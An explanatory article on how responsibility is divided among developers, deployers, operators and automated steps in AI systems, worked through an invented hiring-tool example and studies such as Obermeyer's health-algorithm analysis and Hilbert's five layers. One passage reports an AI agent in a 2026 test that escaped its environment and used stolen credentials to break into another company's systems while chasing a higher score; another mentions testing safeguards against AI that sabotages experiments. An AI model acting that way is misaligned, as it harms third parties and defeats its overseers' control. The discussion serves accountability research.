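# Allocating responsibility across human and automated steps in AI systems

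## What does it mean to allocate responsibility when part of the work is automated?

Allocating responsibility in an AI system means working out who answers for which part of a result that people and machines produced together. The question arises wherever an organisation hands some steps of a decision to software and keeps others for its staff, as in hiring, lending, medicine, public benefits and war. The lawyers, engineers and philosophers who have written about it do not always mean the same thing by "responsible", so much of the work is separating those meanings.

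In an invented example, an employer screens 1,000 applicants with a tool from an outside vendor. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The employer has set the cut-off at 60, so the tool passes 200 people and rejects 800. A recruiter may overturn either result. One of the 800, a well-qualified woman who scored 57, asks who turned her down.

Quite a few people decided something along the way:

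- Supervisors at other companies decided, years ago, whom to hire and promote, and the vendor later used records of those choices to train the tool.
- At the vendor, a manager decided what the score should predict, and engineers decided which records to use.
- An executive at the employer decided to buy the tool.
- The employer's head of hiring picked 60, and also decided how many hours the recruiter would get for checking.
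- The recruiter let the 57 stand, or never opened the file.

An automated step is one whose result a machine produces without a person deciding that particular case. Computing the applicant's score of 57 and comparing it with the cutoff of 60 were both automated steps that came between these choices. A human decision point is a point where a person chooses something that changes what the system does or what follows from it. Picking 60 was a human decision point even though the head of hiring had never heard of the applicant, because she would have gone through with a cutoff of 55.

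The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The employer is the deployer, which puts the system to use in its own work. The recruiter is the operator, the individual who runs, supervises or reviews the system at the time of use. The EU's AI Act uses slightly different terms. It calls whoever puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider". "Deployer" was almost new to EU law when the Act adopted it. Yesiltuna (2026) found it earlier only in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive. "Operator" is the term most likely to mislead, because in Article 3 of the Act it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others, mostly companies, and would not include the recruiter.

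### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, start with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four things it can mean. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, a failure to act or a consequence.

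Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for it by asking whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set (lawyers shorten this to NESS). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set that guarantees the outcome, and the set would not guarantee it without that condition. For the applicant, one such set is a score of 57, a cut-off of 60 and a recruiter who leaves the result alone. Without any one of these, the rejection no longer follows, so the tool, the head of hiring and the recruiter all count as causes. So do the engineers, if other training records would have given her a higher score. The test identifies causes but does not rank them by importance.

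Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job or position. These can be plain tasks, moral duties or legal duties, but an AI system can have only tasks. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable role should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Suppose the recruiter is told to "check the results" and has one eight-hour day for all 1,000 applicants. The instruction is unclear, and just under 29 seconds per applicant is too little time to follow it, so the role is unreasonable whether or not she makes a mistake.

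Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or bear a penalty. In the common-law countries that Porter and colleagues describe, a crime usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Negligence, the most widely used civil claim, requires that someone owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

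Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Porter and colleagues analyze this responsibility in two layers. An outcome is attributable to someone who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. It is then fair to ask that person for reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

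A person or organization can have one of the four kinds of responsibility without the others. The supervisors whose old promotion decisions ended up in the training data bear only causal responsibility for the 57, since they owed this applicant no duty and could not have foreseen her case. A compliance officer who joins the employer a week after the rejection to audit the tool has a role responsibility for its fairness but did nothing to cause the rejection. The head of hiring may have picked 60 because 200 interviews would fill the calendar, without ever asking whether someone with 57 could do the work. If no law forbids that, there is no liability, but 800 people have a fair complaint about the carelessness. Under vicarious liability, the employer may have to pay for a civil wrong the recruiter commits in the course of her work, even if its directors trained and supervised her well.

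That last case doesn't quite fit one part of the scheme. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. This is right for negligence, but under vicarious liability, someone must still have caused the harm while a different party pays for it. Their more general point, that causing something is never enough for liability or blame, still holds. It also matters in practice. NHS England advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because it suggests blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone, and that investigators can trace causes freely if they keep the four kinds of responsibility separate.

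The tool can be causally responsible for an outcome and can be assigned a task, but it can bear no other kind of responsibility. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and the dominant view in philosophy is that they are not moral agents either. Some arguments for that view are that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding, but Porter and colleagues base theirs on the claim that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. On that view, "the tool rejected her" may be true as a causal statement, but it does not establish who must answer for the rejection.

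### In, on and out of the loop

The recruiter's share of responsibility depends heavily on how the employer has fitted her into the process. People usually describe such roles as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the term "human in the loop" has several origins. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave definitions that people still repeat. A weapon with a human in the loop can attack only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous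 when someone was nominally on the loop but supervision was too limited to matter.

These terms have since spread to so many settings that their meanings have become unclear. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "in the loop" now covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they can stop or change it.

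By this test the recruiter is on the loop, because the tool's results stand unless she overturns them. If every rejection needed her approval before it went out, she would be in the loop, even if she approved all 800 without reading them. Baum and Laux state that such an approval step may protect applicants less than a well-prepared person who can intervene. Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it, and making a person one of the steps leading to a decision is not enough to achieve this.

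The head of hiring is harder to describe in these terms, because they shaped every result in advance without watching any of them. Baum and Laux treat setting such limits as a form of "on the loop" control, which they call anticipatory, if the person can observe how the system behaves and revise the limits. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), has a separate label, "human in command", for people who set the rules and limits within which an AI system works. Someone who is absent when the system runs may still have more control over the outcome than the person watching it.

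### Stages and levels of automation

The word "automated" is also too coarse to describe a whole process. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choosing stage, the paper gives a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

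In the screening example, the tool might gather information by pulling job titles and dates out of each CV, which is almost wholly automatic once the applicant has uploaded the file. The analysis, which produces the score, is fully automatic. Choosing is partly automatic, since the machine applies a rule that a person wrote and another person can reverse the result. Some employers would let the software act on the result by sending the rejection letters, and others would have the recruiter send them.

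A scale of automation levels can hide a difference in kind. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux observe that this is exactly where the human's approval stops being required and the human can only intervene to stop the action. That one-level change makes a large difference to responsibility. If a recruiter falls ill, rejections wait for her approval at level 5 but go out without it at level 6.

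The stages also explain why a human signature at the end is little evidence of human control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a common error the belief that a process is not automated as long as a person makes the final decision. By the time the recruiter sees a score of 57, software has already determined which facts about the applicant count and how they combine. When operators rely heavily on such recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

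### The problem of many hands

Finding everyone who had a part in the rejection does not settle which of them should answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual remedies were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for asking what each individual had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

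Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The claim is often true in organisations, where one official can easily replace another, but if it excuses the first person it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. On his account, an act should count as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. For example, no one in particular is responsible for "the rejection of 800 people", but the head of hiring is responsible for "setting the cut-off at 60 without checking what a 57 means".

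AI increases the number of people involved in the work and spreads them over more organisations. The vendor in the example may well have built its tool on another company's language model, run it on a third company's servers and bought labelled data from a fourth. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. That figure covers the industry rather than any one product and omits private deals, but it gives a sense of how far back a supply chain can run.

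Knowledge of a system's risks can get lost between the suppliers who build it and the deployer who uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. A risk may also appear only in use, when two components that were harmless separately are combined. The employer could ask the vendor every sensible question and still not learn why the applicant scored 57. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how control and knowledge are also split in the case of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own, so that no participant has a complete view of the risks.

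When part of the work is automated, each person can sometimes answer for a different piece of the result, which is untidy but workable. Sometimes the blame falls on whoever was nearest, here the recruiter, who would then be what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. There can also be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, for as long as they stay unchanged. Its framework draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which show what informed people believe about accountability but cannot by themselves prove that it is impossible.

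Thompson concedes that even after every individual has taken a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm. His own remedy is for organisations to name people in advance whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits that this involves still more people. At the employer, it might mean naming one person who must check each quarter how applicants just under the cut-off of 60 would have done, and who has the power to change the cut-off. Thompson wants such people to be both independent and knowledgeable, and he sees that these requirements conflict. The head of hiring, for example, probably knows most about the cut-off but is not independent, having chosen it.

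## Where do human decisions enter the making and use of an AI system?

People make decisions at every stage of an AI system's life, and they make most of them before the system handles its first real case. Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, gave legal scholars an early step-by-step account of these decisions in machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example data and uses them to make predictions. They divided the work into eight steps: defining the problem, collecting data, cleaning it, reviewing summary statistics, splitting the data into training and testing sets, choosing a type of model, training it, and deploying it. They called the first seven "playing with the data" and the last "the running model".

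Lehr and Ohm complained that lawyers wrote almost entirely about the running model. To detect this habit, they proposed a "subject test", which looks at the nouns an author uses for whatever makes the decision. An author who writes only "system", "model" or "algorithm" has probably overlooked the programmers and statisticians. Lehr and Ohm also had a practical reason to study the early steps. These involve much more human work than the running model does, so they give regulators more opportunities to intervene, for example by making engineers keep records or by forbidding types of model that nobody can interpret.

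The article focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and covers deployment only briefly. Language models require further decisions, such as how to rate the model's answers and what standing instructions to give it. Developers don't follow the steps strictly in order, since they may return to the data after a poor test result.

### Turning an aim into a target

An employer wants good employees, but databases don't record "good" directly, so someone has to pick a measurable stand-in. Lehr and Ohm suggest measures such as whether a person wins promotion, how long they stay, and how much overtime they work. In the screening example, a manager at the vendor makes this choice without any automation. Suppose she chose promotion within three years. If she had chosen length of service instead, the tool would have scored applicants differently, and the one who scored 57 might have scored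 70 or 40. Measures that are cheap and easy to collect are tempting, but Lehr and Ohm warn that choosing for convenience raises the risk of a mismatch between the employer's aim and what the tool predicts.

The choice of what an algorithm predicts can greatly affect its results, as a case from American health care shows. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who might benefit from extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, but its designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care held down spending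 on them.

The algorithm predicted cost, its target, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an engineer who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. The harm was in which patients got help. The algorithm automatically flagged those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

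The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Among the highest-scoring 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors had a say in enrolment, but their decisions offset little of this effect. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random at each score level.

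The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the rest of the model's design, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reported that the lesson Obermeyer drew was that people should be angry at themselves for what they told the algorithm to do.

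### Data, training and testing

The vendor's engineers decide which records to collect, and the supervisors' past promotion decisions serve as the labels. Software can do most of the copying and merging. But the records contain no job outcomes for the people those companies turned down. Lehr and Ohm describe the same gap in lending. A credit model is trained on defaults only among people who received loans, so it will probably be less accurate for people like those lenders used to refuse. A vendor would get a different model if it paid for trial placements of people employers normally reject.

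Engineers also make choices when they clean the data. If a value is missing, they can delete the person's record or have software guess the value. Deleting 100 people from a dataset of a million does little harm, unless all 100 belong to a group with only 1,000 members in the dataset. A crude guessing rule fills in the most common value, so if 55 of 100 people are men, it records a person whose sex is missing as a man. Lehr and Ohm call such decisions judgement calls that no strict mathematical rule can settle.

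The engineers then choose a training objective, a formula that scores the model's predictions, and software adjusts the model to get the best score. The simplest formulas treat all mistakes alike. For the screening tool, though, rejecting a qualified person (a false negative) may be worse than passing an unqualified one (a false positive), and engineers can often build that preference into the training. With a ratio of 5:1, each false negative counts as much as five false positives. Engineers can also add a penalty for large differences between groups.

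Training is almost entirely automated. Engineers choose the type of model and its settings, start a run, look at the result and start another, but they do not decide how much each fact about an applicant will count. Chance also affects the result. In statistics, a model's "variance" is how much its prediction about the same person would change if engineers retrained it on different samples of data. A tool with high variance might have given the applicant a score of 57 with one sample and 61 with another, and no one at the vendor would have chosen either number.

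If the vendor uses a language model to summarise CVs, human decisions also enter through feedback on the model's outputs. Most such models first learn to predict the next piece of text, which is a poor guide to what makes a summary useful. Developers therefore have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce more like the ones the raters prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer's staff write the rating guidelines, the raters apply them, and software uses the ratings to adjust the model. Raters who prefer a confident tone will produce a different summariser from raters who prefer summaries that mention missing dates.

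For testing, engineers hold back part of the data, commonly 20 to 30%, and try the finished model on it. Software computes the error rates, while people decide which errors to measure and what result is good enough. Lehr and Ohm point out that the held-back data come from the same source as the rest, so the test may miss changes in the world after data collection. Testing also can't reveal a badly chosen target. For example, the health algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost.

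### Release, cut-offs and use

Managers at the vendor decide when the tool is ready to sell, and an executive at the employer decides to buy it. After that, software sends applicants' details to the tool. If the managers had released the tool later, there would have been time for more testing. If the executive had bought it only to sort applications for staff to read, with no automatic rejections, the score of 57 would have affected the applicant much less.

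Next the head of hiring sets the cut-off. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified. The same scores then give quite different results at 60 and at 50:

| | Cut-off 60 | Cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 200 | 350 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 120 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 80 | 190 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 80 | 40 |

At a cut-off of 60, the tool makes one false positive for each false negative. At 50, it makes nearly five, which is close to the 5:1 ratio that engineers could have built in during training. With the lower cut-off, the recruiter reads 150 more files and finds 40 more qualified people, including the woman who scored 57. If each file takes ten minutes, that is 25 hours of work, or a little under 40 minutes for each extra qualified person. Someone has to judge whether finding them is worth that time, because no calculation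 can settle it. The head of hiring would also see the 25 hours in her budget, but she has no record of the 80 qualified people rejected at 60.

With a language model, the employer can also write standing instructions, such as to mention gaps in employment or leave them out. The recruiter then decides what to ask, and the software writes the answer. If she asks for a ranking of the 200 people who passed, the answer won't include the applicant, but it may well do so if she asks for the strongest people who scored between 50 and 59.

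Monitoring is the last step, and employers can easily automate the wrong part of it. Software can report every month on how the people they hired are doing, but those reports don't cover the applicants they rejected, so someone has to decide to check those applicants. If the employer interviewed 20 of the 800 rejected applicants at random, it could expect to find two qualified people. If it instead interviewed 20 who scored between 50 and 59, it could expect to find about five, which might be enough to make the head of hiring reconsider the cut-off.

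### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sorts decisions like these into five layers. Martin Hilbert works on communication and computational social science at the University of California, Davis, and published the article in PNAS in October. He has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, which may be relevant to his argument that existing law, with a few reforms, can assign responsibility to the people at each layer.

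| Layer | What people decide | Who decides, according to Hilbert | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | Investor, developer | The vendor's manager chooses promotion as the target |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Developer | Engineers choose the records |
| 2. Deployment | Use, audience, instructions, safeguards | Provider, deployer | The head of hiring picks 60 |
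| 3. User interaction | What to ask of the system | End user, consumer | The recruiter asks for a ranking of those who passed |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to accept or correct results | End user, consumer, operator | The recruiter lets the 57 stand |

The top layer, layer 4, is harder to assign to one group than the table suggests. Hilbert lists only a system's users there, but elsewhere in the article he expects companies to keep watching for harm too. In the screening example, the recruiter can correct one result at a time, and only the employer can arrange interviews with rejected applicants.

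To grade responsibility across the layers, Hilbert compares AI systems to dice. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen the odds but not any particular roll. Now suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. The maker can't say when this will happen but knows that it sometimes will, and a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%. That is about right for one particular number, but in his example any number will do, and then it is about 0.08%.)

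In this comparison, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides. Its makers shaped the odds without choosing the words that any user sees, but they can still know a lot about those odds. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use its chatbot in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The company cannot predict what the chatbot will write to any one of them, but it can expect to have such users.

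A person's responsibility rises with how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. Hilbert takes this scale from criminal law, where it runs down from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A person is responsible even for an output they didn't want if they chose to run a system with a foreseeable risk of outputs of that kind. The head of hiring did not intend to reject this applicant, but she could foresee that a cut-off of 60 would turn away some qualified people who scored just below it. The company behind the language model could foresee faulty summaries in general but knew nothing about the vacancy.

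The scale works less well for the recruiter. If she opened the file and left the 57 unchanged, her decision was the most specific because it concerned one named woman. Yet she may have had less than half a minute to make it. Hilbert says that specific intent often comes with more control over the system, but it doesn't here. Anyone applying his scale would have to assess separately how much time and power each person had. Otherwise, the largest share of responsibility could go to whoever happened to handle the case last.

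### Does the chain ever break?

Hilbert claims that every existing AI system can be traced back to human intentions, because every kind of machine learning needs an objective before it can start, and a person supplies it. Even in unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled answers, a researcher chooses what the software should look for. The only possible exception he sees is a system that rewrites its own objective and ends up with goals that do not derive from any human input.

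Hilbert argues that when a system does something unexpected in pursuit of a goal people gave it, this deepens their responsibility for that goal rather than breaking it. The example is a 2026 security test that OpenAI ran with safety classifiers switched off, to measure what its model could do. The AI agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of an unaffiliated company, Hugging Face. The campaign lasted four and a half days, and about 17,600 of the agent's actions were later recovered. The agent was pursuing a higher test score, and nobody had asked it to break in. The goal alone seems a weak basis for Hilbert's claim, since every test has a score to maximise. The decision to switch off the safeguards is a better basis, because it made this kind of trouble easier to foresee.

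Training on AI feedback makes the claim harder to defend, because a second model replaces the human raters. People may write a set of principles, which the second model then uses to judge a huge number of answers, most of which no person will ever read. This automates what used to be many small human decisions. Hilbert accepts that this lengthens the chain at layers 0 and 1 but denies that it breaks the chain, because someone still gave the supervising model its purpose. That seems right, since the people who wrote the principles did shape the result, but they may be unable to say how a change of wording would alter it.

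The same thing can happen to the engineers' work. A manager at the vendor might tell an AI agent to make the screening tool more accurate. Overnight, the agent writes new training code, runs 300 experiments, drops some of the information about applicants and recommends the best version. The manager chose the aim and approves the result in the morning, but the agent made the judgement calls in between, which are the ones Lehr and Ohm wanted lawyers to notice in 2017. This weakens their practical argument, which relied on people doing most of the work in the early steps.

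*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes ways for AI companies to track this change in their own research. The metrics cover how much of the work AI does, how far it takes part in significant decisions, and the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and what it gets. Companies could also test whether their safeguards would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments. Anthropic has reported figures on AI's role in its development work and on the company's ability to oversee and stop the agents doing that work.

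*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that many such metrics lag behind events, and that none sets a level at which automation has gone too far. It also finds that no existing proposal makes the pace of development depend on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. The manager's case has a similar gap, because a log would show that she gave her approval but not whether she could have explained what the agent had changed.

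### Control or only ancestry?

Tracing an output back to a human choice may therefore establish very little about who is responsible for it. An article on AIhub argues that talk of a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from the human decisions in every training run and deployment choice, but it also acknowledges that no single actor controlled every link in the chain. Control requires both choice and foresight, the same conditions Porter and colleagues set for attributing an outcome to someone. A person who lacked either is only part of the result's causal history, like the supervisors behind the old promotion records.

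The designers of the health algorithm had control over the choice of target. They could have measured the consequences of their choice and picked another target, and a new target removed most of the disparity. The luck of the training sample is at the other extreme, because an engineer could have drawn a different sample but had no way of knowing that it would lift this applicant above 60.

Many cases fall in between, and Hilbert is sometimes too quick to see a decision in them. He cites a child-safety benchmark on which chatbots' scores for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Hilbert attributes these scores to commercial choices. The gap between companies supports him, since it shows that better results were possible. The drop from 90% to 77% is more ambiguous, because the scores alone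 don't show whether OpenAI accepted it in exchange for something else or whether it was an unforeseen side effect.

Hilbert replies to doubts of this kind that the chain is "only more or less attenuated". In his view, weak control lowers a person's share of responsibility but doesn't eliminate it, and he expects the chain to get longer as AI systems direct other AI systems. The reply is consistent, but it greatly weakens the original claim. He says that a system which escaped all inherited human intention would no longer be machine learning as we know it, so no machine-learning system could be a counterexample. An unbroken chain guarantees that there is always someone to question, but how much they should answer for depends entirely on how attenuated the chain is, and Hilbert offers no way to measure that. He would divide the shares by a rule, as courts have long done with fault.

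His favourite comparison, with parents, supports the same conclusion. A parent who lends the car to a 15-year-old for driving practice is responsible for lending it, for the teaching and for the supervision, not simply for being the parent. By that standard, the vendor's manager is responsible for letting an agent rebuild the tool overnight and for approving work she had not understood, provided she had the time and the means to understand it.

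## How can the chain of human and automated steps be drawn and recorded?

An organisation can describe the chain in advance by writing down who is supposed to do what, or it can have its systems keep a record as they run. Investigators usually need both, because the plan shows whose job a step was and the record shows what happened at that step.

### Responsibility matrices

The simplest option is a RACI matrix, a table that managers widely use to divide up a project's work. Each row is an activity and each column is a role. A letter in a cell shows whether that role does the work (R, responsible), answers for it (A, accountable), gives advice (C, consulted) or only hears about it (I, informed).

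Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, drew up a matrix for a prototype in which software decides on a bank's short-term loans. Five of its eight activities, rearranged by letter, look like this:

| Activity | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a new version of the model | Data scientist | Data scientist | Business manager | Chief credit officer, software |
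| Approving it for use | Business manager | Business manager | Data scientist, software | Chief credit officer, audit manager, ethics manager |
| Deciding on one loan | Software | Business manager | Customer | Nobody |
| Handling an ethical concern | Ethics manager | Ethics manager | Data scientist, software | Chief credit officer, business manager, audit manager |
| Creating work tickets for staff | Software | Software | Business manager, data scientist, audit manager, ethics manager | Chief credit officer, customer |

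In a scripted run of the prototype, the business manager asked for fewer credit losses. A data scientist added applicants' ZIP codes to the model, which lowered the expected losses, and asked for the approval request to stress this gain to speed up sign-off. The business manager approved the new version without further checks. Then a customer complained that ZIP codes can stand in for income or demographic group, and the ethics manager had them removed. The weak point is easy to find in the matrix, which entitled the ethics manager to be told about a new version but not to have a say before its release.

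The row for tickets contains a mistake, at least on Porter and colleagues' account, because software can have a task but cannot answer for anything. The row is also hard to reconcile with Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta's own statement that the matrix makes every workflow the software starts traceable to a human role.

A matrix has no arrows, so it doesn't show how one activity affects another. The choice to use ZIP codes influenced every later loan decision, yet the data scientist has no letter in the row for loan decisions. The letter A is also vague, since it could mean that the business manager has a duty to check loans, would have to pay for a bad one, or deserves the blame for it. The tests of HADA consisted of five scripted scenarios and 36 simulated dialogues in which software played the staff and customers, so they don't show whether real employees would follow such a matrix.

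### Drawing an accident in layers

Porter and colleagues use diagrams to keep those meanings apart. Each arrow connects an actor and an occurrence, and its label names the kind of responsibility. They put an asterisk on any decision, action or omission that a machine produced, to show readers that they must look beyond it to answer questions about blame and liability.

In their fictitious worked example, an operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel and sees that it is heading for a collision with a crewed ship. Before the operator can act, the connection drops and the vessel switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on camera lenses that nobody has maintained properly. The collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other ship in time and does not change course. The other crew expect the vessel to follow the international rules for avoiding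 collisions. When they realise that it won't, they have no time to turn, and several of them die.

To draw this, Porter and colleagues first choose one consequence, the fatal collision, and leave the resulting fuel spill aside. They then add one kind of responsibility at a time:

1. The causal layer includes the lost connection, the signal that the operator never sent, the dirty cameras, the manufacturer's decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install, and the system's own omissions*.
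2. The role layer adds the duties of the communications provider, the operator, the vessel's owner and manufacturer, the sensor maker and the company that developed the AI.
3. The liability layer has a solid arrow for a claim that succeeds, here one against the manufacturer, and dashed arrows for claims that might. Claimants may prefer to sue over the cameras because a fault there is much easier to prove than a fault in the AI.
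4. The moral layer asks who had control and could have foreseen the result.

The last layer shows that the operator was not at fault for failing to send the signal, which was impossible without a connection. It also leads to a question that did not come up in the first three layers, which is whether the operator could have warned the other ship by raising an alarm. This question needs a new box in the diagram. A matrix would probably not have led to the question, because it starts from duties someone has already assigned.

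The diagram cannot establish the facts, which are assumed for the example, and it doesn't rank the causes. Porter and colleagues also left out lawmakers, regulators and certification bodies to keep the diagram readable. This is a large omission here because the vessel could run autonomously only where regulators had agreed to it.

### Looking for missing and overloaded roles

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) developed a related kind of diagram that can be used before an accident. It adds resources, such as datasets, software tools and warnings, with arrows showing who uses them. A team of engineers, lawyers and people from the field first lists everyone who will operate the system and everything they will rely on. The team then works backwards to the developers and suppliers behind each item.

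Next the team goes through the diagram with a set of guidewords, a technique from safety studies of industrial plants. For each task, it asks whether the work could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, early, late or incorrect, and who would suffer if it were. In the screening example, the team would mark the recruiter with 1,000 applicants and one working day as "overloaded", and would mark the check on how rejected applicants would have done as "missing", because nobody has that job.

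Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The tool rates as high or low a patient's risk of a related condition or a crisis such as a heart attack in the next six months, and a doctor uses the rating as a second opinion. The exercise exposed several problems:

- Nobody had the task of checking the general-purpose software tools used to build the predictor, though a bug in them could affect its predictions without anyone noticing.
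- Unknown staff at many clinics had filled the training database over many years, and the data were patchy for some groups of patients. The team gave the AI developer the task of checking the data and compensating where possible.
- No organisation had the task of writing good-practice guidance for AI of this kind.
- The doctor was the remedy for almost everything else. If a prediction was wrong, or the explanation that came with it was unhelpful, the plan was for the doctor to talk to the patient and rely on clinical expertise.

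The last item is the most useful finding, because the analysis had made the problem worse. Each new safeguard gave the doctor another task and lengthened the consultation, and a tool meant to help was increasing the risk the doctor carried. A team that filled in gaps without then asking who was overloaded would have missed this.

The method still lacks a proper test. Ryan and colleagues write that they need to show it has found and relieved real problems. They could compare their diagram with the facts after an accident, but causing an accident to test the method would be unethical.

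### Decision provenance

In computing, provenance is a record of where data came from, what happened to it and where it went. Scientists use such records to make their results reproducible. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes extending these records to everything that leads to a decision or follows from it, across all the systems and organisations involved. They would also cover the companies that sent and received the data, how the systems were configured and what staff did.

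They were concerned with chains of connected systems. For example, a faulty sensor may feed a prediction that one company stores and another company's software later acts on. When something goes wrong, the sensor is many steps back in the chain, and investigators may not know that its owner was involved.

There are two main ways to capture the record. Programmers can write logging into each application, which keeps the record focused but captures only what they thought to log. Or the operating system or cloud platform can log every flow of data between programs, which misses less but can produce an enormous volume of records. Neither method captures what an employee was thinking, so someone has to write that down. Singh and colleagues expected that most organisations would need a mixture.

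The chain can be recorded in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for linking things (such as a dataset or a letter), activities, and the people or programs behind them. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV for documents that AI helps to write, so that an auditor can look up which version of a model drafted a passage and which reviewer approved or changed it. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), however, most provenance tools mainly capture what the computer executed and leave the reasoning and responsibility behind a decision less clear.

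### The screening example as a map

A map of the applicant's rejection can combine these methods. The rows follow the order of events, and the last column lists what an investigator would find if the employer had made no special effort to keep records.

| Step | Who or what performs it | Who could have changed it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting staff at other companies | Supervisors | Their employers | Lists of promotions, without reasons |
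| Choosing promotion as the target | Vendor's manager | Vendor's directors | Design memo, confidential |
| Choosing and cleaning the records | Vendor's engineers | Vendor's manager | Data and code, confidential |
| Training the model | Software | Vendor's engineers | Model file, until an update replaces it |
| Buying the tool | Employer's executive | Employer's board | Contract |
| Setting the cut-off at 60 | Head of hiring | Executive | Current value, without date or reason |
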